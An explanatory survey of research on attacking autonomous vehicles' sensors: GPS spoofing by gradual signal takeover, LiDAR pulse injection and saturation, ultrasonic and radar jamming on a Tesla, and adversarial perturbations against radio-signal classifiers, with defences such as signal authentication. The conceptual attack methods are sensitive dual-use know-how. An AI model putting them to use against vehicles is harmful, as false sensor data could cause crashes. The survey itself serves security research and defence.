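# Adversarial attacks on GPS, LiDAR and radio signals in autonomous vehicles

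## How an autonomous vehicle uses satellite, laser and radio signals

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or other vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes using sensor data. The software must estimate the vehicle's position, the position and speed of nearby objects, and what other road users will do next. Satellite navigation helps locate the vehicle. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) sense its surroundings, and short-range radio carries messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment.

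Outsiders can also transmit the kinds of satellite, laser and radio signals that an autonomous vehicle uses, so an attacker can try to give the vehicle false data without touching it. Researchers have been studying the extent of this threat since 2008. Only part of their work concerns machine learning. A neural network may detect the pedestrian in a LiDAR scan, but a GPS receiver calculates its position using geometry, and a digital signature on a radio message is either valid or invalid. What an attacker has to do depends heavily on how the vehicle processes the signal.

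### Satellite positioning

Global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is the general name for a satellite positioning system. GPS is the American system, while Russia runs GLONASS, Europe runs Galileo and China runs BeiDou. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its location and the precise time from an on-board atomic clock. The receiver records the signal's arrival time and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, according to the US government's poster *How GPS Works*. From an altitude of 20,350 km, the signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to arrive. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

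An ordinary receiver has a cheap quartz clock that is nowhere near good enough for this, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite it measures

ρ = ‖x − s‖ + c·b

where ρ is the measured distance (the "pseudorange"), x the receiver's position, s the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Position has three coordinates and the clock error makes four unknowns, which is why the receiver needs at least four satellites. It starts from a rough guess, works out how far the predicted distances miss the measured ones, corrects the guess and repeats until the misfit is small. There is no training data and no classifier anywhere in this.

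A GPS receiver measures a signal's arrival time by matching the signal against a fixed pattern. *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), the public specification of the GPS signal, assigns each satellite its own sequence of 1,023 binary steps, which repeats every millisecond in the ordinary civilian signal. The receiver generates the same sequence and shifts its copy until the two line up. The size of the shift gives the arrival time, and a feedback loop then keeps the copy aligned as the satellite and vehicle move.

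This matching also lets a receiver work with very weak signals. The specification guarantees a minimum of −158.5 dBW, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, for the main civilian signal near the ground. *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, a set of slides from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, compares the task to seeing a light bulb from 23,000 km away and puts the signal below natural background noise. A mobile phone one kilometre from its mast delivers a signal over a million times stronger. Even a weak transmitter therefore has a large advantage over the satellites if it is nearby and on the right frequency.

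The civilian signal has a second weakness: its code is public and carries no proof of origin, so a receiver can check that a transmission has the right form but not who sent it. The "anti-spoofing" mode described in the specification replaces a separate precision code with an encrypted one and leaves the civilian code unchanged. Weeden (2025), a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, describes the same split across satellite systems, with open signals for anyone and encrypted signals for military and other authorised users.

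Cryptography could close much of this gap. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo system officially started a service for authenticating its navigation messages, according to a news item carried alongside GPS Daily's *US Space Force launches first reprogrammable navigation satellite from L3Harris*. The equivalent work for GPS is still at the planning stage. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026), a set of slides from April 2026, lists the US Department of Transportation's task as developing the requirements and a strategy for implementing them.

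Chimera is one candidate for authenticating satellite signals, and it protects the distance measurement as well as the data. The satellite hides small secret marks in its ranging code, and the operator publishes the key shortly afterwards. A receiver that has stored the signal can then check for the marks, which a forger could not have placed without the key. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes Chimera as an experiment on a US Air Force test satellite, with an adapted version proposed for a future GPS service.

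Machine learning can be used to check the position that a GNSS receiver has already computed. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes deep-learning models that predict the vehicle's position from its other sensors, so that a large difference from the receiver's position can trigger an alarm.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection and converts the delay into distance:

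d = c·t/2

Here t is the time from firing to return, and the division by two accounts for the light going out and back. A surface 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 nanoseconds. If a return comes 100 nanoseconds later than it should, the point moves 15 metres further away. (The same slip in a GNSS measurement would cost 30 metres, since that signal travels one way only.)

The sensor fires each pulse in a known direction, so the distance and the horizontal and vertical angles give one point in space. Many thousands of pulses produce a three-dimensional set of points called a point cloud. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, such sensors can detect objects more than 200 metres away even in bright light. A basic sensor accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at a plausible moment as a reflection, wherever it came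 from, though some newer models vary their firing times or mark their own pulses.

A neural network then processes the finished point cloud, a list of coordinates in no particular order that is dense near the vehicle and sparse further out. The list does not show which points belong to a car and which to the road. Networks built for photographs need a regular grid, so they cannot process the list directly. A common solution is to divide space into small cells and give the network a summary of each. Other networks process the points themselves or combine the two methods. For each suspected object, the network outputs a box around it, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software usually discards boxes that score below a threshold.

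An attacker can send false pulses to change where the points are, or carefully arrange the points so that the network misreads them, and some attacks require both.

LiDAR also helps with localisation, the vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading. In scan matching, software searches for the shift and rotation that best align the current scan with a stored map or an earlier scan. False points can therefore cause errors in localisation as well as in object recognition.

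### Radar

Car radar measures distance by a less direct route. Instead of timing a single pulse, it transmits a sweep, or chirp, whose frequency climbs at a steady rate S. An echo from distance d comes back after 2d/c seconds, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the outgoing and incoming signals and measures the difference:

f = 2·S·d/c

A higher difference frequency means a more distant object. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the resolution as c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies the sweep covers. With a sweep of one gigahertz, the radar can separate two surfaces about 15 centimetres apart.

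Radar measures speed by comparing the echoes from successive sweeps. A moving car's distance hardly changes between sweeps, but at the 77 GHz typical of car radar the wavelength is only about four millimetres, so even a tiny movement measurably shifts the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle). The rate of that shift is the Doppler frequency f_D, and the speed towards or away from the radar is v = λ·f_D/2, where λ is the wavelength. Phase differences between neighbouring antennas give the object's direction. Radar measures speed directly, whereas a camera or an ordinary LiDAR has to infer motion from successive frames.

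Phase repeats after a full turn, so the radar measures too low a speed for an object moving faster than a certain limit. Parked cars and buildings also appear to move because the radar itself is moving.

All the processing up to this point uses fixed mathematics, chiefly the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The result is a block of numbers giving the signal power at each combination of distance, direction and speed. In the conventional design that *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024) describes, a fixed statistical test then usually picks out the cells in this block that hold a target by comparing each cell with its neighbours. A learned classifier then decides whether the selected points belong to a pedestrian, a vehicle or road infrastructure.

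Systems vary a lot in where the learning starts. The radar branch of a racing car in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses fixed rules to filter out doubtful points and group the rest by distance and speed, in under three milliseconds. RaMOD instead gives a neural network the whole block of numbers, on the grounds that reducing it to points discards weak but useful echoes. The network estimates the vehicle's own motion, suppresses echoes consistent with stationary objects and then looks for moving road users. On the team's own recordings of city and motorway driving, it scored 80.8% on a standard measure of detection quality, 15.7 percentage points above the best rival that used the same input. To fool the racing car's radar, an attacker has to satisfy some thresholds, and with RaMOD there is also a trained model to mislead.

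### Communication radio

A radio receiver turns the incoming wave into I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the signal's amplitude and phase at successive moments. Each sample can be plotted as a point, with I as the horizontal coordinate and Q as the vertical one. The point's distance from the origin is the amplitude, and its angle is the phase. The transmitter encodes data by moving this point. In the simplest scheme, which civilian GPS uses, one phase stands for 0 and the opposite phase for 1. Faster schemes use more positions, so each stands for several bits.

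Decoding reverses this by fixed rules. The receiver locks on to the carrier wave, corrects for distortion, assigns each sample to the nearest permitted position and uses redundant bits to repair errors. If the receiver follows a known standard, the possible schemes are set in advance or the choice is given at the start of the transmission, so it doesn't need a modulation classifier, a learned model that identifies from I/Q samples how the sender encoded the data. Such classifiers are used mainly for monitoring the airwaves and in radios that must handle unfamiliar signals. Much of the research on fooling neural networks by radio targets these classifiers, so its findings may not apply to cars.

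V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") covers radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. In Europe the basic type is the Cooperative Awareness Message, in which a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. A car can use these messages to detect a vehicle that a building hides from all its sensors.

V2X standards provide for digital signatures, which the sender computes with a private key and the receiver verifies with a matching public key that a trusted authority has certified. A valid signature shows that the message came from a holder of approved credentials and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the content is true, and the position in the message normally comes from GNSS. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on commercial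 vehicle and roadside units, using false satellite signals that simulated trips at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. They report that the attack degraded the service without being detected, and they conclude that V2X communications "are not secured". That wording is a little broad, since the false data came in through the positioning receiver. Better signatures would not have helped, because the vehicle would still have signed a wrong position.

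### From measurements to steering

In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the software structure that most of this research assumes. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead, near the edge of the lane. Perception detects the cyclist in the sensor data, while localisation determines the vehicle's position on its map. Tracking links the detections from successive frames into one object with a path and a speed, so it can bridge a frame in which the detector missed the cyclist. Prediction extends the path a few seconds ahead. Planning selects a trajectory, perhaps one that slows the vehicle and leaves more room, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

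Perception relies most heavily on learned models, and prediction often uses them as well. Localisation, tracking and control rely on geometry, statistics and models of how a vehicle moves. Some newer systems use a single network trained to go from sensor data to a driving decision, so the division into modules doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues don't cover these systems.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, happens at two places in this structure. To estimate its position, the vehicle combines GNSS with scan matching, wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. To perceive its surroundings, it combines what cameras, LiDAR and radar detect. The racing car, for instance, finds objects with each type of sensor separately, fuses the results and passes them to a tracker, which feeds the planner. Object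 detection can also depend on the position estimate. The racing car's software discards radar points outside the track boundaries, and it needs the car's position to locate those boundaries. A large enough position error could presumably make it discard radar points from a real competitor on the track.

The standard tool for fusing position is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate by weighting each new measurement by its assumed reliability. Take a vehicle on a straight road, with position as a single number. From the last estimate and the vehicle's motion the filter predicts a position x, with variance P. Variance is the average squared error, so P expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Then a measurement z arrives, say from GNSS, with variance R for the measurement's assumed noise. The update is

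K = P/(P + R)

new estimate = x + K·(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)·P

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If the prediction is 100 metres with P = 1 m² and GNSS gives 105 metres with R = 4 m², K is 0.2 and the estimate moves to 101 metres. After a long tunnel without satellites, P might have grown to 16 m². With the same prediction and measurement, K would then be 0.8 and the estimate would move to 104 metres. Researchers later exploited this change in weighting in GPS attacks.

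R describes ordinary noise, and the formula has no term for a falsified measurement. An attacker's smooth, steady signal can look like a very good one. Designers often add a check that rejects measurements too far from the prediction, which stops large jumps but is less effective against small ones.

### The kinds of attack

Jamming overwhelms a real signal with interference so that the receiver cannot use it. Weeden compares it to shouting over a nearby conversation, and mentions truck drivers who disrupt GPS to escape their employers' monitoring. A self-driving car next to such a truck might lose its satellite position for a while and have to rely on its other sensors. Jamming V2X can keep the car from receiving a message, such as a warning about a broken-down vehicle just beyond a bend.

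Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver or sensor accepts as real. Spoofing GNSS signals makes the receiver compute a wrong position or time. If a car in the middle of its lane computes a position one metre too far to the right, the controller will steer left to compensate, towards the traffic in the next lane.

Two further terms describe an attack by its effect on what the vehicle perceives, regardless of the method. An injection attack makes the vehicle perceive an object that is not there. For example, the car might brake hard for a phantom vehicle on a motorway that is clear ahead, and the driver behind might run into it. A removal attack makes the vehicle miss an object that is there, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. LiDAR spoofing can do either, because shifting points can create a false shape or break up a real one.

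An adversarial perturbation is specific to learned models. It is a small change to an input, computed to make the model err. Write f for a classifier, x for its normal input and v for the change. The attacker looks for a v such that

f(x + v) ≠ f(x), with ‖v‖ < ε

where ‖v‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. One version of the problem asks for the smallest v that alters the output. For radio signals the natural limit is power, so the attacker asks what a given amount of transmitted energy can achieve. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow any kind of transformation in place of simple addition, and also require the altered input to stay within the range of legitimate signals. On the road, a slightly altered point cloud might turn a cyclist into a "signpost", and the prediction software would then expect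 the cyclist to stay put.

Adversarial perturbations differ from jamming because their size is limited, whereas enough noise will break any classifier. Ordinary GPS spoofing doesn't require a weakness in a neural network, because the receiver solves its equations correctly but its inputs are false.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's inner workings. If the target is a neural network, the attacker can use its structure and parameters to calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can only try inputs and watch the results, or build the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which it quite often does. Modas and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial knowledge.

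The LiDAR literature also uses "white-box" and "black-box" in a second sense, which can be confusing. Sato and colleagues call a spoofing attack white-box if it requires knowing the sensor's scanning pattern in advance, and black-box if it doesn't. Neither label refers to the neural network that reads the point cloud, so an attack can be white-box with respect to the sensor and black-box with respect to the network.

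Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of trials or frames in which the attack had its intended effect. Interpreting this rate requires a baseline, which is how often the same effect occurs without an attack. If a detector already misses a distant pedestrian in 30% of frames, a removal attack with a 35% success rate has achieved very little.

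## First false signals sent to GPS receivers and vehicle sensors, 2008–2017

Early research on sensor deception came before attempts to fool vehicles' neural networks. The main experiments targeted GPS receivers, LiDAR, cameras, radar and parking sensors, mostly on a laboratory bench. Only one team tested its attacks on a moving car, which was parking at the time.

### Satellite signals

A 2001 report for the US Department of Transportation warned that civilian GPS was open to spoofing and criticised the lack of public information on what a spoofer made from commercial parts could do. To find out, Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues built one, which they described in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (2008). According to MIT Technology Review (2008), the group had been developing a software-based receiver to study how solar flares affect GPS satellites when Humphreys realised that the same system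 could produce false signals.

Researchers from a US national laboratory had already spoofed a GPS receiver in 2002, using a signal simulator, an instrument for testing GPS equipment. Schneier (2008), in *GPS Spoofing*, reported that an attacker half a mile from a truck could override its GPS signals. But a simulator's signals are normally out of step with the real ones, so the receiver either loses its lock on the satellites or its clock jumps. Humphreys and colleagues thought receivers could easily detect this, for instance by flagging any time jump above 100 nanoseconds. The four manufacturers they asked knew about spoofing but had added no defences and doubted that the threat was serious.

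The 2008 device avoids the jump by first matching the real signals. It receives the satellites' signals and generates copies that arrive at the target in step with the originals, so the receiver's code matching still peaks in the same place. The spoofer gradually raises the power of the copies until the receiver tracks them instead. The attacker can then slowly shift the false peaks, which changes the measured arrival times and moves the computed position. If the shifts for all the satellites are consistent with one another, the receiver registers only a smooth movement.

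The team demonstrated the attack without broadcasting a signal or using a vehicle. Transmitting on the GPS frequency would have broken US rules, so they recorded real signals from six satellites, mixed in the false ones digitally and fed the result to a receiver of their own design. The published sequence shows the takeover of one satellite's signal in about 30 seconds.

A vehicle can also compare GPS with its inertial sensors, but these drift. If an accelerometer has an unknown constant error b, the position error after t seconds is

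½·b·t²

With b = 0.01 m/s², the drift reaches 18 metres after one minute. The vehicle has to tolerate drift of this size, so an attacker who shifts the position slowly can stay within the tolerance. Humphreys and colleagues estimated that a receiver with a stable clock and good inertial sensors could withstand this for several hours before a patient attacker succeeded, but they did not test the estimate.

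The team proposed two software checks. The first looks for the real signal, which is still present after the takeover. The receiver subtracts the signal it is tracking and searches the remainder for a second copy. To cancel the real signal, the attacker would have to know the path to the antenna to within centimetres. For a short time after the takeover, though, the leftover signal looks much like a reflection from a building. The second check looks for navigation data that arrives slightly late, as it would if the spoofer had to receive each bit before repeating it. The team got this check working on a receiver, but an attacker can partly defeat it by predicting the data, most of which repeats. The team concluded that only cryptographic authentication could stop a sophisticated attack.

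A later article in GPS World reported that no civilian receiver tested in Humphreys's laboratory had withstood this kind of takeover, though those tests, too, used cables or shielded enclosures. In 2014, Bhatti and Humphreys reported using the technique to covertly control moving ships at sea. An autonomous car has more ways to notice a false position than a ship in open water, including its wheel sensors and LiDAR, but a much smaller error can put it in the wrong lane.

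### LiDAR pulses

In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues described in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* how they sent false light signals to an ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR with four scanning layers and a range of up to 200 metres. Using less than $60 worth of commodity hardware, they detected the sensor's pulse and sent a pulse back. The only object in front of the LiDAR was a wall one metre away, but during the attack the sensor also reported echoes at 20 and 50 metres.

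A simple relay has a geometric limit. Suppose the attacker is at distance a and the equipment takes a time τ to respond. The light needs 2a/c to travel there and back, so the LiDAR measures a total delay of 2a/c + τ and calculates

d = c·(2a/c + τ)/2 = a + c·τ/2

Since τ cannot be negative, the false point can't be closer than the attacker. Any delay in the electronics pushes it further away.

Petit and colleagues could not get a false point closer than 20 metres, which they blamed on a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits. That delay accounts for only 9.6 metres. They may have forgotten to halve the distance for the return trip, or the true delay may have been longer.

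By adding a controlled delay, the researchers could choose where the false points appeared, and they produced copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The sensor's built-in tracking software treated these copies as objects, usually labelling them "unknown big" and sometimes "car". It did not track them reliably, however, and gave one false wall three different identity numbers in under half a second. The experiment did not show how a driving system that relied on this tracker would respond to a large object whose identity number kept changing.

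The team ran these tests indoors, without a vehicle or its planning software. They did not measure the attack's maximum range, but noted that the LiDAR's pulses spread apart with distance and become harder to catch. TechSpot nevertheless reported that the system could fool cars from up to 330 feet away and force them to take evasive action. The paper mentions a range of 100 metres, but only for the laser component.

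*Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed how to create false LiDAR points closer to the sensor than the attacker's device, overcoming a two-year-old limit. The attack uses the steady firing rate of the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 layers. An attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the next will leave and send light that arrives before a relay of that next pulse could. With their device 12 metres from the sensor, the team produced false points between the two. Varying the sensor's firing times unpredictably prevents this, but a plain relay can still create points behind the attacker because it responds to each pulse after the pulse arrives.

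Shin and colleagues never produced more than ten false points, however they adjusted the attack. The points covered about two degrees of the sensor's view, or 1.9 metres at a distance of 55 metres, which is about the width of a car at roughly the braking distance from 60 mph. A real car that far away would return only about 20 points, because the sensor, in the setting the team used, measured every 0.1 degrees horizontally but had two degrees between its layers. A nearby car would return far more. Whether ten points could pass for an obstacle therefore depended on the software that processed them. The team tested no such software, since Velodyne supplied no object recognition with the sensor.

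Their other attack was saturation. A light sensor's output rises with the brightness of the light up to a limit, then hardly changes. A bright enough light at the LiDAR's own wavelength pushes the sensor past this limit, so it no longer registers real echoes. A weak source produced random false points in its direction. A strong source blinded the LiDAR across a whole sector, and real objects there disappeared from the scan. The effect normally covers only one sector because the rotating sensor has to face the light to receive it. However, when strong light hit the curved glass cover at an angle, false points also appeared in other directions, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light.

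Shin and colleagues concluded that saturation is easy to detect but impossible to prevent entirely. A car could respond by slowing down and pulling over, but it would have to do so with part of its view missing. The team also got point injection to work outdoors in sunlight, though again on a sensor and not on a moving car. Attacking a moving car would require keeping the light aimed at the sensor as it moved.

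### Cameras, parking sensors and radar

Blinding a camera takes less skill. Petit and colleagues tried several light sources on a Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera that warns drivers about hazards. In a lit room, most of them barely changed the picture. A laser pointer hid the background behind it, and when the team switched it on suddenly, the camera's automatic exposure did not recover. Some of the other blinding times in the paper mostly reflect how long the light was on. In one case the camera was blind for 5.3 seconds, but the picture returned 0.3 seconds after the light went off.

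They also tested the effect on the warning system by playing dashcam footage on a tablet in front of the camera and giving the system a speed reading of 130 km/h. With the laser on, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the display. This was still a bench test, but it showed how the attack changed the output a driver would see.

The first tests on complete cars came in 2016, when Yan, Xu and Liu presented *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at the DEF CON hacking conference. Their main target was a Tesla Model S, which had a forward camera, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors but no LiDAR.

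Ultrasonic sensors detect obstacles within about two metres by timing sound echoes. The team drowned out these echoes with noise at a similar frequency. They first tested eight standalone sensor models, which failed in two opposite ways. Some compared the incoming sound with a fixed threshold, registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle at zero distance. Others raised their threshold to suppress the noise, but this also suppressed the real echo, so they reported no obstacle.

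In their slides for *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and Xu report that jamming stopped the Tesla, an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan and a Ford Fiesta from warning of obstacles they had already detected. The Tesla's parking display could be jammed from up to ten metres away. When the Tesla was parking itself, or moving under its "summon" feature with the driver outside, jamming made it ignore obstacles and hit them, but the jammer had to be within about a metre. In one demonstration, the car ran into the jammer and broke it.

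The team also tried false echoes. An ultrasonic sensor uses only the first echo, so a false one has to arrive before the real one. The distances on the Tesla's display jumped around, and sometimes it showed an obstacle where there was none.

The radar test was more limited. The team placed a cart of equipment two to three metres in front of a stationary Tesla, and the dashboard showed the cart as a car. The team then transmitted interference in the radar's frequency band, which hid the cart's echo in noise. Every time, the car vanished from the dashboard at once and came back when the interference stopped, whether Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was on or off.

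The researchers had less success spoofing the radar. While varying the frequency sweep of their signal, they "happened to observe" the displayed car's distance changing periodically. Shin and colleagues credit them only with jamming the radar, which seems fair, since the researchers did not show that they could make an object appear at a chosen distance. Researchers did this in later work.

The team again tested cameras on a bench. An LED pointed at the lens whited out the picture, and a laser blinded the camera for about three seconds. The laser permanently damaged the chip when held close for longer. Infrared LEDs had no effect, which the team attributed to a good filter. Petit and colleagues had found infrared very effective in the dark, so results for one camera evidently don't carry over to another. Xu told Forbes in *Hackers Fool Tesla Autopilot Into Making Obstacles 'Disappear'* (2016)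 that the team's LEDs also blinded the Tesla's camera, but the paper reports no such test and no effect on the car's steering or braking.

### The confidence that remained

Tesla told Forbes that it had been unable to reproduce "any real-world cases that pose risk to Tesla drivers", and it planned no update. Xu agreed that such attacks were unlikely in practice. The radar equipment alone cost about three times as much as the car, and the team had not dared to try it on a moving Tesla in case the car sped up and hit the equipment. Petit called the research good work, but Business Insider quoted him as saying that it still had to show whether the car "would actually collide into an object". The team had shown this for the ultrasonic sensors at parking speed, but Petit's objection was sound for the radar and the camera.

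After these results, it was still possible to believe that the false signals were crude and that a well-designed vehicle would discard them. This belief rested partly on confidence in redundant sensors. Craig Smith, author of the *Car Hacker's Handbook*, told Forbes that a car should stop if its sensors seriously disagreed, and that "spoofing multiple signals correctly is still very difficult". Two years later, Zoz suggested in the conference slides *Hacking Driverless Vehicles* that a robot's robustness might depend on how well it discounts one bad sensor.

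The belief also depended on the software that interprets sensor data. A scatter of ten points or a wall that keeps changing identity doesn't look much like a car, and a detector trained on real traffic might well ignore it. Inputs designed to fool neural networks existed mainly for cameras. Zoz noted that most were white-box and did not yet work reliably when conditions such as the viewing angle changed.

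Shin and colleagues doubted that redundant LiDARs would protect a vehicle, because an attacker could blind several at once. They also argued that combining different types of sensor was not a definitive solution, because researchers had already jammed or spoofed each type. That argument is incomplete, since attacking each sensor separately is much easier than making them all report the same false object. But nobody had shown that cars could detect when their sensors conflicted. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, reviewed 184 papers and found no evidence that vehicles on the market could resist some of the newer attacks, although they knew of no significant attack on a public deployment.

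In 2019, Cao and colleagues optimised false LiDAR points against a neural network to test whether learned detectors could be trusted. In 2020, Shen and colleagues spoofed GPS on a system that combined it with LiDAR and inertial sensors, to test whether redundancy protected against attack.

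## Fooling classifiers of radio signals, 2016–2026

In 2016, radio engineers were starting to recognise signals with neural networks. Earlier software identified a signal's modulation, the way the sender encodes data on the radio wave, from statistical features that an engineer had chosen. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy instead trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input, directly on I/Q samples. Much of the later research uses their network or their public dataset of 220,000 short, computer-generated signals, which covers 11 types of modulation at 20 noise levels. Each signal has 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers.

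Researchers soon trained networks for related tasks. A protocol classifier distinguishes Wi-Fi from 4G or 5G without decoding the signal. Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler explain in *Application of Adversarial Machine learning in Protocol and Modulation Misclassification* (2022) that protocol classification can help systems share a frequency band fairly and can expose fake signals. Older methods identify a protocol by a feature such as a stretch of signal that repeats at fixed intervals, but 4G and 5G can share the same feature. A fingerprinting model identifies an individual transmitter from tiny imperfections in its hardware, and other models detect interference.

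A car might use some of these models as well. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, cite a learned detector for vehicle networks that can notice jamming with a tenth of the signal's power. Fingerprinting might help a car check who sent a message. (Learned models also look for GPS spoofing and interpret radar echoes, but they work on different data and face different attacks.)

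Modulation classifiers are mostly used to listen to other people's signals. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) mentions interception systems, and jammers that switch on when they recognise a target. The "attacker" in this research is therefore often a sender hiding from an eavesdropper, and the attack has to keep the message readable for the intended receiver.

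### Why a small change is enough

A linear model shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 256 input values by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆

A positive score means one modulation and a negative score means another. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker changes each of the signal's 256 values by 0.05, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, for a total of 1.28. A signal that scored −1 now scores +0.28 and gets the wrong label.

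Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Changes with random signs typically shift the score by √256 × 0.005 = 0.08, a sixteenth as much as the attack does. Noise would need 16 times the amplitude, and so 256 times the power, to match the attack.

Radio engineers express such power ratios in decibels (dB). A factor of 10 is 10 dB, a factor of 100 is 20 dB, and the factor of 256 is about 24 dB. If the signal's values are typically around 0.5, the perturbation in this example has a hundredth of the signal's power, or 20 dB less.

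A neural network isn't linear, but for small changes it behaves roughly like a linear model. The gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error changes with each input value, takes the place of the weights. The basic attack in this literature, the fast gradient sign method, changes every value by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here η is the perturbation and L is the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label.

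### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), Sadeghi and Larsson attacked the 2016 network with full knowledge of its parameters. For each signal, their algorithm tried every wrong modulation and chose the one that needed the smallest perturbation. The network misclassified every signal once the perturbation was about as strong as the background noise, which is a tenth of the signal's power when the signal is 10 dB above the noise. Zhang and colleagues later found that the same network classifies about 80% of strong signals correctly without an attack.

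This attack needs a new perturbation for every signal, and the attacker has to know the signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most signals. They found the most damaging direction for each signal in a sample and extracted what these directions had in common. The pattern halved the network's accuracy at a power 10 dB below the signal's, while noise of equal power did much less harm. It worked almost as well when shifted in time, so the attacker would not have to synchronise it with the signal.

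A universal perturbation they computed on a different network was also nearly as effective. They called this a black-box attack, but Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* that the attacker still had the target's training data.

### From the classifier's input to the air

Flowers and colleagues objected that Sadeghi and Larsson had added the perturbation directly to the network's input, which in practice would require an attacker to break into the receiver's signal processing. They distinguished this "direct access" from two kinds of attack over the air, in which either the sender adds the perturbation to its own signal or a separate device transmits it. They simulated direct access and the sender's own perturbation, and left the separate device to later work.

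With direct access, the fast gradient sign method pushed accuracy below the one in 11 (9%) expected from random guessing when the perturbation was 10 dB below the signal. Ordinary noise needed 8 dB more power, or more than six times as much, to do the same. This advantage is much smaller than in the linear example.

The team also trained versions of the network that read 128, 256 or 512 samples at a time. Without an attack, the version with the longest input was the most accurate. When the perturbation was stronger than 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and the version with the shortest input was the most accurate. This may be because, as in the linear example, each additional input value lets the attacker shift the score a little more.

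The attack became less reliable over the air. In tests on BPSK, the two-phase scheme that civilian GPS also uses, with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal, an eavesdropper with very clear reception almost never recognised the modulation. One whose signal was only 10 dB above the noise still got it right 20% of the time. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate also raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by about ten percentage points, and with a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, a timing shift of four samples raised it by 20 points.

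The perturbation also uses the sender's power and disturbs the message. For BPSK, the sender needed about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate. The effect was much larger for QAM16, a faster scheme with 16 positions on the I/Q plane. With a perturbation 4 dB below the signal, the intended receiver got about 16% of the bits wrong even without noise.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, examined the case that Flowers and colleagues had left open, in which a separate device transmits the perturbation. The receiver then gets

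r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

where x is the sender's signal, δ the attacker's perturbation and n the noise. Hₜ and Hₐ describe the two radio channels, meaning how distance, obstacles and reflections change each transmission's strength and phase on its way to the receiver.

In the linear example, a channel that shifts the phase by half a cycle reverses the sign of every change, so the score moves by 1.28 in the wrong direction for the attacker. A channel that cuts the amplitude to a tenth reduces the movement to 0.128. When Kim and colleagues sent Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation through a simulated urban channel, it had almost no effect at low power. The attack worked again once they designed the perturbation for that channel.

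In a simulation with two receivers, a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel fooled that receiver and left the other unaffected. To fool both, the researchers had to design a single perturbation for both channels together, which they call a broadcast attack.

They also built universal perturbations, which don't depend on the current signal. One used 40 earlier signals and exact knowledge of the channel. It outperformed an attack that used the exact signal but only a statistical description of the channel, so in this simulation knowing the channel was more useful than knowing the signal. The universal attack was far weaker when the attacker lacked exact knowledge of the channel and also had to design the perturbation on a network with a different structure. Under those conditions, it did about as well at high power as an attack that ignored the channel. This makes black-box attacks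 look less practical than Sadeghi and Larsson's results had suggested.

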